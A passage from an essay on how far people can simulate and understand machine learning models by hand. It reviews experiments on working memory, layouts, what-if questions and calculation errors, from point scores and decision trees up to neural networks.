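The students who relied on memory made errors. The hardest game, the one with three rules, took up to ten times as long to solve as the easiest. Zhang and Norman suggest that three or four memorised rules filled most of working memory and left little for planning. In the second experiment, nobody made an error. Games with more rules still took longer to solve, so the games had not become trivial.

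This is strong evidence that the way a task presents its rules can change how hard it is, even when the rules stay the same. It is weaker evidence about printed models. The cups made most illegal moves impossible or messy, which partly explains the absence of errors, whereas a sheet of paper can't prevent misreading. But paper does keep each number next to its label. On a printed CHADS₂ sheet, the 2 is printed beside "earlier stroke", so a doctor doesn't have to remember which item counts double.

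Software designers use the same principle when they grey out unavailable menu commands, so that users don't have to remember when each one works. According to van Nimwegen (2004), several studies had found that problems get easier as more of the information is available outside the head. He also cites Zhang and Wang's complaint that nobody had investigated exactly how this affects working memory.

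The closest evidence on intermediate results comes from the pulley problems. In a 1997 experiment by Hegarty and Steinhoff, some participants were allowed to write on the diagram, for example by drawing an arrow on each part once they knew which way it moved. Only about half of them did, so allowing notes doesn't ensure that people make them. Among people with weak spatial skills, those who made notes had fewer errors than those who didn't. But participants chose whether to make notes, and those who did may have been more careful to begin with, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference came from the notes.

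Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, makes the general case for offloading with a thought experiment. A man can only add single digits and carry. With a scratchpad, he can multiply numbers of any length by repeated addition, recording the running sum and a counter as he goes. Longer numbers take more space on the scratchpad, but the rule in his head stays the same size. Choi adds that a person who multiplies reliably with a pencil will fail without one, although the rules are identical.

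He concludes from this that people need external memory for any calculation of more than a few steps. The live-value count suggests a narrower claim, that they need it when they have to remember several results at once or one result for a long time. A sum of a hundred single digits has a hundred steps, but many people could do it in their heads because they only have to remember one total.

### Which limit remains

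The three conditions put very different demands on memory, especially for the biggest models. For each model, the table lists what a person has to remember from one step to the next, apart from the input and her place in the calculation. The last row is the example with two inputs and two hidden layers of ten units each.

| | Memorised, no paper | Readable, nothing written | Readable, results written |
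|---|---|---|---|
| CHADS₂ | 5 items with points, 7 risks, the total | the total | nothing |
| Tree of depth 10 | 1,023 tests, 1,024 leaves, the row number | the row number | nothing |
| Small network | 13 parameters, 3 live values | 3 live values | nothing |
| Network with 500 hidden units | 51,001 parameters, 3 live values | 3 live values | nothing |
| Network with two hidden layers | 151 parameters, 4 to 13 live values | 4 to 13 live values | nothing |

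If a person has to memorize the model, its size matters a great deal, but long-term memory sets the limit. Miller's limit of seven items and Cowan's limit of four apply only to the values she must also keep in mind as she simulates the model.

When people can read the model as they simulate it, memory no longer limits the model's size. Working memory still limits how many intermediate results they can hold at once, and the number they need to hold depends on the structure of the calculation. In the table, a network with 151 parameters can require holding more values than one with 51,001. A size budget for people who can read but not write should therefore consider how many results they must hold, and for how long, before it considers the number of terms.

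Writing also removes the limit on how many intermediate values people must remember at once. They only need to remember a single step, which consists of two numbers, an operation and where to put the result. That fits within even the smallest estimate of working memory. Every model in this section breaks down into such steps, and so does a language model with seven billion parameters, though the number of steps and the errors people would make remain obstacles there.

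## Why a fully visible model can still be hard to understand

With a pencil and enough time, a person can work out a written model's prediction step by step. But people also ask questions that a single prediction doesn't answer. An auditor may want to know which applicants a particular rule affects. A doctor may ask how the output would change if the input changed slightly. To answer such questions, the reader has to combine facts from several places on the page, remembering each one while she looks for the next. She could make notes, but she often doesn't know which facts are worth noting until she has seen how they fit together.

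This is the best argument that working memory still matters when everything is written down. It is more modest than Premise 2 because it requires only the facts behind a single conclusion, not the whole model, to fit in memory.

### The same rules as text and as a table

How much a reader has to search and remember depends partly on how the facts are laid out. Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, call two representations informationally equivalent if a reader can infer everything in either one from the other. They call them computationally equivalent if, in addition, any conclusion that is quick and easy to draw from one is also quick and easy to draw from the other. According to *Informational Equivalence but Computational Differences?* (2024), Simon developed this distinction in the 1970s to try to settle a debate about whether the mind contains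 anything like pictures.

Suppose a bank decides on loans by these rules, made up for illustration:

1. Refuse anyone who has missed a payment, unless rule 3 applies.
2. Accept anyone else who has a high income or a guarantor, and refuse the rest.
3. Accept an applicant who has missed a payment if she has both a high income and a guarantor.

The same rules fit in a table:

| | Guarantor | No guarantor |
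|---|---|---|
| High income, no missed payment | accept | accept |
| High income, missed payment | accept | refuse |
| Low income, no missed payment | accept | refuse |
| Low income, missed payment | refuse | refuse |

The two versions contain the same information, but the table makes it easier to see which applicants benefit from having a guarantor. The reader looks for rows where the two columns differ and finds the middle two. With the text, she has to consider two groups separately, keeping the first in mind while she works out the second. Among people who have missed a payment, rule 3 means that a guarantor helps those with a high income. Among everyone else, rule 2 accepts people with a high income anyway, so a guarantor helps only those with a low income.

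The table is not the best layout for every question. The bank accepts exactly those applicants who have at least two of three advantages: a high income, a clean record and a guarantor. This rule is hard to see in either version, but it would be obvious in a point score with one point per advantage and a cut-off of two. The table also grows much faster than the score. With ten yes-or-no facts, the table would need 1,024 cells, while a score would need ten lines.

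The depth-10 tree from the first section is an extreme example. Its printed table makes it easy to find the prediction for one input, but very tedious to find every input that the tree puts in class 4. A reader would have to pick out the 103 leaves whose numbers end in 4 and trace each one back up through ten rows. Yet the leaf for an input x always has the number 1,024 + x, so the tree puts x in class 4 exactly when x ends in 0. A single sentence can replace all 1,023 tests, but hardly anyone would find it by reading the rows. A tree learned from hospital records would rarely have such a shortcut, but the example shows that a reader can see every part of a model and still understand little about the whole.

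Larkin and Simon compared sentences with a diagram on a physics problem about two weights hanging from ropes and three pulleys. Everyone they had seen try the problem in words drew a sketch. They wrote a program that solved it in seven steps, once from a list of sentences and once from the same facts indexed by their position in a diagram. With the list, the program had to examine 138 items because facts about the same rope were scattered over different sentences. It did almost no searching with the diagram, since each step needed only facts from its current location or the one next to it.

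The last step strains memory because the second weight hangs from two ropes, and the text mentions one much earlier than the other. A person working from the sentences has to remember the tension in the first rope, or write it down and find it again, and then check that no third rope supports the weight.

The figure of 138 depends on how the program searches, so it doesn't predict how much longer people would take. Larkin and Simon also stress that a diagram helps only people who know how to draw conclusions from it, which may be why physics professors complain that their students refuse to use diagrams. A well-designed display of a model presumably also helps only people who know how to reason from it.

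### Relations that have to be considered together

A better layout helps less when a single conclusion depends on many facts at once. In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Graeme Halford and colleagues tested how many variables people can relate to one another while the data stay in view. They gave 30 academics bar graphs with incomplete descriptions and asked them to complete the descriptions to match the graphs.

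Each graph showed an interaction, in which the effect of one variable depends on another. In a two-way interaction, people might prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, with a stronger preference for carrot cakes than for chocolate cakes. In a three-way interaction, the size of that difference between carrot and chocolate cakes depends on a third variable, such as whether the cakes have icing. *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration* explains that a person can't interpret an interaction accurately from only some of its variables.

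Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and people did no better than chance on a five-way interaction. The researchers compared each harder problem with a pair of easier ones that had about as much text and as many bars, so the amount of material does not explain the decline. Halford said in the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005) that participants made comments such as "Everything fell apart and I had to go back" at the four-way level.

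*Separating Cognitive Capacity from Knowledge* (Halford, Cowan and Andrews, 2007) later proposed that working memory and reasoning have related limits. Working memory is limited by the number of items a person can keep active, and reasoning by the number of relations between elements she can keep active. This would explain why the academics struggled even with the graph in view, since they could see the bars but had to work out the relations between them.

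A reader can also write the relations down. If every combination of five yes-or-no variables has its own bar, there are 32 bars. She can subtract them in pairs, write down the 16 differences, subtract those in pairs, and continue until one number is left. That takes 31 subtractions, and the sign of the last number gives the direction of the five-way interaction. If she doesn't write anything down, she has to hold up to five values in mind at once, compared with four for a four-way interaction. These counts are close to the limit Halford found, but this may be a coincidence, since the people who traced computer programs in their heads managed about six values. A difference between differences of differences is probably harder to keep track of than a named variable in a program.

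The experiment is therefore good evidence of a limit on the interactions people can grasp by looking. It is much weaker evidence for Halford's remark, in the same press release, that we would not be able to understand a five-dimensional world, because mathematicians work with five dimensions on paper without taking in all five at a glance.

For models, a limit of this kind would apply to the number of variables that interact, which can be very different from the number of terms. CHADS₂ has five items and no interactions, and a score of the same form with fifty items would also have none. But in a decision tree, the effect of one test can depend on the answers to all the tests above it, so a reader may be unable to grasp even a tree of depth 5 as a whole.

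People can make a problem easier to think about by treating several variables as one, but they lose information about how the original variables are related. *Planning Following Stroke* gives the example of speed, which is distance divided by time. A driver who reads her speed off a dial has to deal with one variable instead of three, but she can't tell from the dial how her speed would change if she covered the same distance in more time. The hidden units of the small network work the same way. Once the reader has found that h₁ is 4, she can use that number without thinking about x₁ and x₂. To answer a what-if question about x₁, she has to go back to the formula for h₁.

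Material is harder to understand when facts that belong together are separated. Cognitive load research, which studies how teaching materials burden working memory, calls this the split-attention effect. A student who has to look back and forth between two places and combine what she finds has less capacity left for understanding it. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (Ross, Chen and colleagues, 2021) cites the psychologist John Sweller's argument that understanding comes from explaining how elements interact. On this view, explaining interacting elements one by one makes the material harder to understand, even though each explanation is simpler.

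Ross and colleagues applied the idea to models that turn a few numbers into a picture or a curve. In one task, users adjusted all the numbers and watched the output change until it matched a target. In the other, used for comparison, they guessed one hidden number using examples shown elsewhere on the screen. Performance on the first task distinguished much more reliably between models built to be understandable and models known to be tangled. But the tasks also differed in how much feedback they gave and how much of the model they showed, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of split attention.

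### What people do with visible coefficients

A linear model has no interactions, so a reader who can see all of it should find it easy to understand. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this with models that predict apartment prices on the Upper West Side of New York. In the first experiment, they randomly assigned 1,250 people, recruited online, to five groups. Four groups had a linear model to help them. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and it either showed or hid its coefficients, the numbers by which it multiplies the features. The fifth group had no model.

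Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. For nearly all of the apartments, the two models gave the same price, rounded to the nearest $100,000, so the groups with a model got almost the same advice and differed mainly in what they could see of the model. They first practised on ten apartments. For each of twelve more, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves.

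The people who saw two coefficients guessed the model's predictions most accurately, as the researchers had expected. The two-feature model adds $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, and people seem to have learned these figures quickly. In a pilot for a later experiment, people who had seen the figures gave estimates for new apartments that were close to the model's before they saw its prediction.

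The people who saw eight coefficients made the worst guesses, even worse than those who saw none. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence, but they found the same pattern among 750 new participants when they cut the prices to a tenth.

This result is strange because the group with eight coefficients had everything it needed to work out the exact answer. Limited working memory can't be the whole explanation, since a weighted sum requires holding only two intermediate values at a time, however many terms it has. But the numbers were large and participants got a flat $2.50 for the whole session, so they had little reason to do eight multiplications for each of twelve apartments. Unwillingness to calculate would explain why they got the answers wrong, but not why they did worse than people who couldn't calculate the answers at all.

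Participants who saw the eight-feature model's coefficients may have used a few and neglected the rest. Halford similarly told the University of Queensland that a worker with too many variables to consider may fall back on a simplified version of the task. The model also gave a negative weight to the total number of rooms, which Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think may have confused people. Participants who saw no coefficients could at least go by the predictions from the practice round.

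More worryingly, showing people how the model worked made them worse at noticing where it went wrong. The last apartment, which the researchers had invented, had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. Both models added $1,050,000 for the bathrooms alone and put the price far too high. People with a model gave higher estimates than people without one, and those who could see the coefficients corrected the mistake less than those who could not.

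Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two explanations. People might focus so much on the coefficients that they overlook the odd combination of rooms. Or they might anchor, or stay too close to a number they have already seen. Participants who could see how the model worked would correctly guess that it predicted a high price, and that guess was still on the screen when they gave their own estimates.

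In a third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before hearing anything about a model, and could revise their estimates afterwards. The gap between visible and hidden coefficients disappeared. This fits both explanations, because these people had already studied each apartment without distraction and had their own first estimate as an anchor.

The fourth experiment separated the two by not asking its 800 participants to guess the model's prediction. They had no guess of their own to stay close to, and the gap returned. Some participants also saw a message in red when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The message led people to correct the mistakes more, and among those who saw it, there was no significant difference between visible and hidden coefficients.

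"Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability" describes the problem as information overload, but its fourth experiment used only the two-feature models. Two coefficients are fewer than either Miller's or Cowan's estimate of working memory capacity, which are seven and four chunks. In the first experiments, the number of features also did not seem to have much effect on whether people caught the mistake, although an overloaded memory should have coped much worse with eight coefficients than with two. The remedy added a sentence telling people where to look, and did not reduce the amount of information. These results suggest a limit on attention, with the coefficients distracting people from the apartment itself.

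People overlook things in very small displays even when there is no model to distract them. Boger and Franconeri (2024), in *Reading a graph is like reading a paragraph*, showed people simple bar graphs for 15 seconds and asked them to remember at least two interesting patterns. Each graph contained something improbable, such as a child who got shorter between the ages of 10 and 12. 44% of viewers missed this when another child's bar was between the child's two bars, but nobody missed it when the two bars were side by side. The other graphs gave similar results, with up to 58% missing the oddity in one arrangement and at most 32% in the other.

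The four bars in the child's graph are few enough for most people to remember, but they make six pairs, and Boger and Franconeri think people may be able to compare only one pair at a time. A viewer with 15 seconds and no particular question has to choose which pairs to compare, and she mostly chooses neighbouring bars. If someone had asked her whether either child had shrunk, she would surely have found the answer. The small network's thirteen parameters make 78 pairs, so a reader without a question has far more ways to miss the pair that matters.

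In the apartment study, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues read their own model's coefficients to find where it would fail. They saw that it would overvalue extra bathrooms and used this to design the unusual apartments. They point out that this would have been harder with a hidden model. The coefficients distracted the participants but helped the researchers, because the researchers were looking for a failure and had time to find one.

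Memory, attention and effort seem to matter to different degrees in the two results. Attention best explains why people missed mistakes. People may have guessed poorly with eight coefficients because they were unwilling to calculate, because they had trouble combining eight quantities by eye, or both. Experiments in which people fill in a worksheet can better distinguish these explanations, because they make people do the arithmetic.

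### Length and nesting

If interactions are harder than long sums, a formula's structure should affect readers more than its length does. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020) tried to measure this directly in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*. They generated 1,000 random formulas from basic arithmetic, powers, square roots, sines and cosines, and asked multiple-choice questions about them in an online survey. Half of the questions tested simulatability. One asked whether (5x₁ + 1)/cos(x₂ − 3.14) is closest to −410, −41, 410 or −20.5 when x₁ = 8 and x₂ = 6.28. The numerator is 41 and the denominator is about −1, so the answer is −41. The other half, which they classed as decomposability, asked how a formula behaves as one variable varies over a range, for instance whether it is always defined.

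They received 334 responses, with 2,672 answers. For each kind of formula, they multiplied the share of correct answers by people's average confidence, and then fitted a simple model to the result as a percentage:

score = 79.1 − 0.2 × symbols − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 × direct nestings of non-arithmetic operations

Every variable, constant and operation counts as a symbol. Adding "+ 3x" to a formula adds four symbols, two of which are operations, and lowers the score by 1.8 points. Taking the cosine of a formula lowers it by 4.1 points, or by 8.6 if the formula's outermost operation is already non-arithmetic, such as a square root. A nested cosine therefore lowers the score nearly as much as five extra terms. A linear model with eight features scores only about 11 points lower than one with two, although its 33 symbols make it slightly longer than any formula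 the survey could have contained.

This ranking agrees with the count of live values, which extra terms don't increase but a second hidden layer could increase a great deal. Each layer added to a neural network nests one round of clipping inside another. Clipping is easier than taking a cosine, though, so the survey's weights shouldn't be applied to networks without adjustment.

The weights are also rough. The fitted model accounts for only about half of the variation in the scores, and Virgolin and colleagues had 73 data points after merging formulas of the same kind. They pooled the two types of question, so readers can't tell from the weights whether nesting makes a formula harder to calculate, harder to reason about, or both. Some of the penalty for cosines must come from people who have forgotten their trigonometry, since someone who doesn't know that the cosine of 3.14 is about −1 will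 get the example wrong however good her working memory is.

### When more detail helps

An experiment by Kulesza and colleagues, which Ross and colleagues summarise, suggests that explanations should not leave out most of a model, although the apartment study might seem to support doing so. The researchers showed people different visualizations of a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees. They then interviewed people about how the model worked and scored each person's understanding as the number of accurate statements minus the number of inaccurate ones. People understood the model better when the visualization covered all of it and contained nothing false, even when this made the visualization much more complex.

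A fuller explanation gives people more true things to say, which may partly explain why they scored higher with one. The score also measures how well people know how a model works, which they can know without being able to predict its output or catch its mistakes. Still, if the extra detail had simply overwhelmed people, they should have made more false statements, which would have lowered their scores.

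Differences in how researchers questioned people may explain much of the disagreement between the studies. Someone interviewed about a model has to engage with the explanation, while an online participant who only has to name a price can ignore it. Ross and colleagues note that two other research groups also found that explanations did better in studies where people had to think aloud than in settings where they could ignore the explanations.

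## Simulatability and the limits set by time and error

A person who fills in a worksheet has to work through the model, because most blanks need a number from an earlier one. But she can still run out of time or make a mistake, and both become more likely as the number of steps grows. Simulatability therefore depends on how many steps she can complete correctly in the time she has.

### What the demand requires

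Under Lipton's test, a model is simulatable if a person can carry out every calculation from input to output in reasonable time. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, add that the person must work without a computer and get the correct output. They did not apply the computer condition strictly, since their worksheet let people type one awkward calculation into Google.

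The definition doesn't specify who the person is, which aids she may use, how long she may take or how often she has to be right. CHADS₂ is simulatable for a doctor who has the printed sheet and a minute, if an occasional wrong total is acceptable. It may not be simulatable for the same doctor without the sheet, or for a patient who doesn't know what a transient ischaemic attack is.

Lipton suggests that simulatability has two subtypes, one based on the total size of the model and the other on the computation needed for one prediction. In a balanced tree, the two come apart very quickly, because each new level doubles the size of the tree but adds only one test to a prediction. At two seconds per test, the times are:

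| Depth | Tests in the tree | Time to read them all | Tests per prediction | Time for one prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 1 minute | 5 | 10 seconds |
| 10 | 1,023 | 34 minutes | 10 | 20 seconds |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 24 days without a break | 20 | 40 seconds |

A tree of depth 20 is therefore hopeless to simulate if we judge it by its number of parts, but easy if we judge it by the number of steps in a prediction. The two counts are roughly equal in the small network, because a prediction uses every parameter. A model can also have far more steps than parts. Applying the rule "replace x with 3.9 × x × (1 − x)" a thousand times takes 3,000 operations, even though the rule has one parameter and fits on one line.

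Lipton concludes that no type of model is intrinsically interpretable, since a deep tree, a long list of rules or a linear model with very many inputs could be less transparent than a compact neural network. For trees, this depends heavily on whether simulatability is judged by the size of the model or by the number of steps per prediction. The small network is far more compact than the depth-10 tree but takes more steps per prediction, 21 compared with 11. A balanced tree would take more steps than the network only once it was 21 levels deep, with about two million tests.

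The number of steps per prediction matters to someone checking a single decision, while total model size matters more to an auditor reading every rule. The limits below apply to the person checking a decision, because that person has to work out the model's output.

### Exact answers and estimates

People use "simulate" both for calculating a model's output and for guessing it. Participants in the apartment study had to guess the model's prices and could use any method, including a feel for its earlier predictions. A person can guess well without following the model's steps, and someone able to follow every step may still be unable to guess the output in advance.

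An estimate is often enough when the output is a yes or a no. One of Slack and colleagues' worksheets is for a logistic regression, a model that adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. The answer is "yes" if this number is at least 0.5, which happens exactly when the total is at least zero. People could do the conversion on Google, but anyone who noticed this equivalence could have skipped it. In the example the paper prints, the first product is about −44, the second is about +20, and the other three are negative or zero, so two rough multiplications are enough to show that the answer is "no".

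This shortcut works only if the total is far from zero. When it is close to zero, a small rounding error can change the answer. Some people also need the exact figure. Slack and colleagues give the example of a defence lawyer who may want to verify the risk score a machine learning model gave her client. A rough estimate won't reveal a small error that put the client just above a cut-off.

### How time and mistakes add up

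The time a calculation takes is the number of steps multiplied by the seconds per step. Suppose a person has the same chance e of making a mistake at every step, and that mistakes are independent. She gets through one step without a mistake with probability 1 − e, so she gets through n steps without a mistake with probability (1 − e)ⁿ.

If she has a 1% chance of error at each step, she completes ten steps without a mistake about 90% of the time, 100 steps about 37% of the time, and 500 steps under 1% of the time. She has about a 90% chance of a faultless run with CHADS₂ or the depth-10 tree, and 81% with the small network. Her chance falls below one half after 68 steps, which take less than six minutes at five seconds each.

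Unless she checks her work, mistakes therefore limit her much more than time does. A patient person could work for an hour, completing 720 steps at this speed, but would have less than one chance in a thousand of making no mistakes.

The formula gives the chance of making no errors, which can be much lower than the chance of getting the right answer, as in a random forest. Suppose a forest has 500 trees of depth 10, each of which votes yes or no. One prediction takes 5,000 comparisons, or about 2.8 hours at two seconds each. A lawyer defending a client could do this by hand, though it would be tedious. If she makes an error in 1% of comparisons, she has practically no chance of getting all 5,000 right, and should expect to take a wrong turn in about 48 of the trees.

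Yet she would probably still get the right answer. If 300 trees should vote yes and every wrong turn reversed a tree's vote, she would lose about 29 yes votes and gain about 19, leaving around 290, still a clear majority. With the rule applied a thousand times, by contrast, an early slip in the third decimal place makes the result useless within a few dozen rounds. So the error a person can tolerate depends on whether the model averages mistakes out or magnifies them.

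Time alone makes it impossible for a person to simulate a large neural network. If a network has a billion parameters and uses each one in one multiplication and one addition, a single prediction takes two billion operations. At five seconds per operation, a person working nonstop would need about 317 years. For a language model of this size, each word or piece of a word would take roughly that long, and for one with seven billion parameters, each would take about 2,200 years.

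Lipton allows the word "reasonable" to cover several orders of magnitude. But 317 years is about 170 million minutes, eight orders of magnitude more than the minute a point score might take, and probably no one would consider both reasonable.

### Checking and sharing the work

A person can catch mistakes by doing each step twice and repeating it if the results differ. A mistake then goes unnoticed only if the person makes the same one both times. If each attempt has a 1% chance of error and the two are independent, the chance of this is at most one in ten thousand. The person's chance of completing 500 steps without an uncorrected mistake rises from under 1% to about 95%, and the work takes slightly more than twice as long.

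She has to check as she goes, though. If she did all 500 steps and then repeated the whole calculation, the two runs would almost certainly differ, and she wouldn't know which was right. Only about one run in 150 is faultless, so she would need around 300 runs on average to get two faultless ones. Checking each line before starting the next would give her the same assurance in about the time of two runs.

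In principle, repeating each step can make even enormous calculations reliable. Requiring five attempts to agree at each step would give roughly an 80% chance of completing two billion steps without an uncorrected mistake. But it would also increase the time needed from 317 years to nearly 1,600.

Real mistakes are also correlated. Someone who thinks that seven eights are 54 will probably think so again a few seconds later, and someone who has misread a 1 as a 7 may do so again. A second person is a better check than a second attempt by the same person, although two people can still misread the same badly printed digit.

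Sharing the work can reduce the time only if the model has parts that people can work on separately. A hundred people could each take five trees of the forest and finish everything except the vote count in under two minutes. The 500 hidden units of the wide network from the first section are also independent, so 500 people could compute one each in about 17 minutes, at five seconds per step. They would then have to combine their results.

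People can't start computing a second hidden layer until the first is finished, and they can't share the tests along one route through a tree, since each answer determines the next test. If the work could be shared perfectly, a million people could do two billion operations in 2.8 hours. But each person would have done only about 2,000 of those operations, so nobody would have worked through the whole model, and we would have to replace "a person" in the definition with "an organisation".

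### Running models with a worksheet

Slack and colleagues tested how well people can simulate models. They recruited 1,000 people online, paid each $3.50, and analysed the answers of the 930 who said they had fully tried and who passed a simple addition test. Each participant ran a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network on one input each, and had to say whether the output was yes or no.

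The models had two, three or five inputs. The researchers trained them on artificial data, so subject knowledge couldn't help anyone. They chose inputs for which half of the correct answers were yes, so someone guessing would be right half the time.

People saw the tree as a diagram and followed it from the top. For the logistic regression, they got a worksheet with one line per input. They multiplied each input by its printed weight, wrote the product in a box, summed the products, added a constant and did the final conversion. For the network, they got the same kind of worksheet for every unit, with one page per layer.

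After each run, the participants answered a what-if question. They saw the same inputs with one value changed and had to give the new output. For the logistic regression and the network, the page showed the calculations they had just done but had no empty boxes for new ones.

| | Correct when running the model | Correct on the what-if question |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% |
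| Neural network | 60% | 54% |

All three results for running the model are clearly better than guessing, but not impressive. Suppose that some people could run a model correctly and everyone else tossed a coin. Then about 54% of people would have to be able to run the tree (77% correct answers), 27% the logistic regression (64%) and 20% the network (60%). The assumption is crude, since people can also make a small mistake and still get the right answer, but it gives an idea of how much of the score could come from luck.

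Occasional slips can't explain results this poor. The longest logistic regression needed about ten multiplications and additions before the final conversion, and with a 1% chance of error at each step, about 90% of people would have done them all correctly. Slack and colleagues think some participants may not have understood the task. In trees, accuracy fell as the number of operations rose, as one would expect if mistakes build up. The other two models showed no clear trend, which fits misunderstanding, because people who misunderstand a worksheet will fail on a short one as well as a long one. However, these two models also covered a narrower range of operations.

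Of the 930 people asked the what-if question about networks, 499 answered correctly. If everyone had guessed, the chance of a result at least this far from 50% (the p-value) would be about 0.03. Slack and colleagues multiplied each p-value by 28 to allow for the 28 tests they had considered. This raised the value to 0.78, so they found no significant difference from guessing. A few people may well have been able to answer the question, but not many.

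The experiment can't show that people can run a network without knowing how it responds to changes, because the task and the aid changed together. People had boxes to fill in when they ran the network and none when they answered the what-if question. They also had to rely on their earlier calculations, including any mistakes in them. The tree needed no boxes in either task, so people could follow the diagram again with the new input, which may be why their score stayed at 77%.

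The paper's example network shows what a good answer would have involved. One input changes from −85 to −89. Before the change, the three units just before the output had values of −0.83, −221.19 and −85.06, which clipping set to zero. The change doesn't affect the first value and lowers the other two, so all three units still output zero and the answer remains "no". A reader who understands clipping can work this out with little arithmetic, but she has to follow the change through two layers.

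The paper's text describes a network with one hidden layer of three units, which with two inputs would have 13 parameters, like the small network in the first section. But the pictured worksheet has two hidden layers of three units each, which makes 25 parameters and about twice as many steps. It is therefore unclear how large a network the 60% refers to.

Participants spent much less time on the what-if questions than on running the models. Slack and colleagues take this as a sign that people were reasoning about the change rather than rerunning the whole model. For the networks, it is just as likely that many participants gave up and guessed.

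Some people took more than half an hour to run a network. Slack and colleagues suspect that these people continued because they feared losing their pay, and that others with less to lose would have stopped. They also found that people consistently failed with the largest networks, and suggest that models with more than 100 operations may be too much for people to run. But only networks had that many operations, so the cause could be the type of model rather than its length. Their count is also higher than the one used here, because they count three operations for each test in a tree (fetching a value, checking whether this is a leaf, and comparing) plus two at the end. A route of ten tests therefore has 32 operations.

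### Rules, tables and trees

Other experiments have kept the model in view for both kinds of question, which makes the comparison fairer. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Isaac Lage and colleagues gave people sets of rules about what food or medicine to give aliens. They chose aliens because nobody has prior knowledge of them. A typical line linked conditions such as "rainy and grumpy" to categories such as "dairy or vegetables". Participants had to recommend something that fitted the rules, check a recommendation, or say whether changing a condition would make a recommendation right or wrong.

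What-if questions were again harder than simply applying the rules. People answered them less accurately and, in most of the experiments, took significantly longer, usually by 14 to 21 seconds. The rules stayed on the screen, so the lack of a written aid can't explain the difference. Answering a what-if question involves applying the rules twice, before and after the change, which may account for much of the extra time.

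Lage and colleagues also varied the rules themselves. Each additional line added about one second to the response time, though this was statistically significant in only one of the two settings. Each new concept, such as a named combination of conditions that other lines then used, added about six seconds. Total size slowed readers much less than the steps they had to carry out, because they could skim most of the extra lines but had to work through every concept to get the answer.

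People also took longer when a concept had its own name and line than when the rule spelled it out in full each time. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) found the same in an earlier report from the project, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* This is surprising, because programmers and teachers usually recommend breaking up complicated statements. It may be that going to another line to look up a named concept and then coming back takes longer than reading one long line.

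None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy, but the researchers had told people to put accuracy first and speed second. In pilot studies with a time limit, accuracy was much lower. People evidently needed more time for complex rules and made mistakes when they didn't have it. The results also come from people who were good at the task. Only 367 of the 900 recruits remained, mostly because the others had failed the practice questions.

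The layout of a model affects how long people take to reach the same decision. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared decision tables with binary trees, ordinary if-then rules and oblique rules, whose conditions combine several inputs in a weighted sum. The participants were business students who had never used any of these formats. People using tables were more accurate, faster and more confident, and most participants preferred tables. Readers can find the right column of a table directly, without working through a series of tests, but the table soon becomes too large when a model has many inputs, as it would for the loan rules.

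Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) come closest to testing Lipton's two subtypes in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, although they didn't set out to. They asked 69 computer science researchers, staff and students to use trees with 3 to 11 leaves that sorted animals into classes such as mammals, birds and fish. They varied the number of leaves separately from question depth, their term for the depth of the deepest leaf a person has to reach to answer the question.

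When people used a tree to classify an animal, question depth, the number of steps needed to reach the prediction, had the strongest effect on how long they took. The number of leaves affected the time only when the question wasn't trivial. But when people rated how comprehensible whole trees were, their ratings correlated much more strongly with the number of leaves (0.97) than with the depth of the tree (0.57).

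This result comes from small trees. A tree with eleven leaves fits on one screen, and total size might affect working time more if people had to turn pages.

Piltaver and colleagues' participants classified 97.6% of animals correctly, and were no less accurate when they had to go deeper into the tree. Slack and colleagues' participants were right only 77% of the time with trees. Piltaver and colleagues used smaller trees with meaningful labels such as "feathers" and "milk". Most of their participants knew what a decision tree was, and everyone had to pass a test question before starting. Whether a tree is simulatable depends a lot on who is running it and how much they have practised.

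Piltaver and colleagues also set a what-if task, with the tree in view throughout. Participants had to say which of an animal's attributes would have to change, which would have to stay the same and which were irrelevant for it to end up in a different class. They answered 87.7% correctly, about ten percentage points lower than when they classified animals. Data mining experts scored 96% and students 83%. The what-if answers were longer, which gave more opportunities for mistakes, so the gap between the tasks isn't purely due to difficulty. Still, the result is consistent with the finding from the alien experiments that what-if questions are harder even when the aid stays in view.

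### Mistakes on hospital charts

Hospitals provide a more practical test, since staff work out point scores as part of their job. An early warning score gives points for each vital sign, such as pulse or temperature, according to how far it is from normal. The total helps staff notice when a patient is becoming critically ill. *Calculating early warning scores* (Prytherch, Smith and colleagues, 2006) compared pen and paper with a handheld computer in a classroom exercise, with 84 scores for each method.

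| | Pen and paper | Handheld computer |
|---|---|---|
| Scores with a wrong or missing entry | 24 of 84 (29%) | 8 of 84 (10%) |
| Scores that led to the wrong clinical action | 12 of 84 (14%) | 4 of 84 (5%) |
| Average time per score | 67.6 seconds | 43.0 seconds |

A score of this kind is about as simple as a useful model can be, but people using a pen got nearly three in ten wrong or left them incomplete. If a score takes about twelve steps, say a look-up and an addition for each of six vital signs, the error rate is slightly under 3% per step. At 3%, a person is more likely than not to finish without an error only if the task has 22 steps or fewer, compared with 68 at 1%.

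Half of the faulty scores would still have led to the right action. As in the random forest, a small mistake often doesn't matter, because a total that is off by one point may stay on the same side of the cut-off. The handheld computer didn't remove all the mistakes, since someone still had to enter the measurements.

### How large a model fits into an hour

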